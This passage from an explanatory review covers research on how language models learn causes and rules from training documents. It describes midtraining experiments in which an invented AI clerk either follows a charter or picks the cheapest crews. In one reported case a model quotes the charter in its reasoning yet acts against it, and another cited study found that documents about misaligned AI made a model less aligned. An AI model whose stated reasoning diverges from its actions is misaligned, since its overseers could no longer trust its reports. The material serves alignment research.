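Both the presence of the records and the values in them affected the model's answers. In a similar comparison over 33 worlds, the model got 16 right with four genuine observational records and 25 right when Xun replaced their values with zeros. The model's weights could support a causal answer, but observational evidence in the context often stopped the model from giving one. Xun suggests that the correlation works as a shortcut because it gives the right answer for most pairs of variables in training, where few pairs are confounded.

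However, the scores overstate the models' causal ability. Every effect in the main training worlds was positive, so a model could do well by assuming that raising X always raises Y. On worlds adapted from CLadder, an existing set of causal problems, models trained with probes nearly always predicted a positive effect, even when the true effect was negative. Xun then trained new models on worlds with effects in both directions. In worlds like those it had trained on, the model that read only probes still followed the true effect, with an average response 0.74 times the size of the true effect, while the model that read both kinds of record hardly responded.

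A version with 0.93 billion parameters also reversed more effects with mixed records (14 of 44) than with probes alone (3 of 50), but its responses were much weaker overall. The study shows that testing whether a model can give the causal answer is a poor way to find out whether it will, but it is relevant to the forum debate only by analogy, because none of these models had to connect a claim stated in words with data.

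Xun also cites a 2023 study by Lampinen and colleagues that is more encouraging about passive learning. Agents that had only watched others act could learn a strategy for discovering causes, provided they could run their own experiments at test time. As in the group's earlier work, explanations helped when features were perfectly confounded in training.

### Documents followed by ambiguous examples

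In the tests closest to the hotel case, researchers first train a model on documents that describe a value or rule, then fine-tune it on examples that fit more than one value or rule. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) did this with preferences about cheese in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained one model on documents that based the preferences on affordability, and another on documents that based the same preferences on pro-American values. They then fine-tuned both on identical conversations about cheese. Each model went on to apply the value from its own documents beyond cheese.

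*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) examined how robust this kind of effect is. The researchers invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can either follow a charter, which ranks crews by qualifications and past assignments and never mentions cost, or choose the cheapest crews. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who followed one of these rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments for which both rules gave the same answer.

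The researchers tested the models on assignments for which the rules disagreed, and each model usually followed the rule in its documents. They then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed to favour the other rule.

| Rule in the documents | After examples that fit both rules | After 2% of the examples favoured the other rule |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the charter | 90% | 13% |
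| Choose the cheapest crew | 92% | 46% |

*How often the model followed the rule in its documents when the two rules disagreed.*

The original examples fitted both rules equally well, as the hotel reviews did. After the changes, the rule in the documents fitted only 8,028 of the 8,192 examples, while the other rule still fitted all of them. The documents then had much less influence.

The two models trained on the charter documents still gave similar answers in conversation. Their answers were about equally accurate on the charter's clauses and about equally likely to express a preference for following rules over making a profit. Yet one model followed the charter 90% of the time and the other 13%, a difference that questions about the charter would not have revealed.

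A similar gap appeared when Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a different model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, rewarding correct assignments that again fitted both rules. A model trained on the charter documents sometimes repeated phrases from them word for word in its written reasoning but still chose the cheapest crew. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the clauses or ignored them.

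The documents also contained many worked examples of clerks who followed the charter, so the models may have learned partly by imitation. To test this, Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning data, which now contained only examples that followed the charter. GLM-4.5-Air obeyed those two clauses 53% of the time if it had read the charter documents and 19% if it had not. The benefit shrank when they replaced the documents' worked examples of the two clauses with descriptions of the same length, so stating the clauses had less effect without demonstrations, even though the model had read them in many forms.

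Most of these results come from a single training run per condition and one invented task. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found a similar weakness with different documents. Training on documents about misaligned AI made a model less aligned in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. Baines and colleagues also cite work by Mayne and colleagues (2026) on models that fail to learn negations from training documents, which would be a particular problem for an article explaining that breakfast does *not* affect the label.

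The cheese and charter documents described values and rules for the model to adopt. Neither set named one of two confounded features as the *cause* of a label. A direct test could use two sets of articles about the hotel reviews, alike except that one names tone as the cause of the labels and the other names breakfast. Both sets would have to mention the two features equally often and contain no labelled reviews, so that the model could not learn from word frequency or by imitation. Researchers would train one model on each set, fine-tune both identically on the 100 reviews, and ask each what decided the labels and whether deleting the breakfast sentence would change them. Each model would then label favourable reviews that don't mention breakfast and complaints that do, with no reference to the articles in the prompt.
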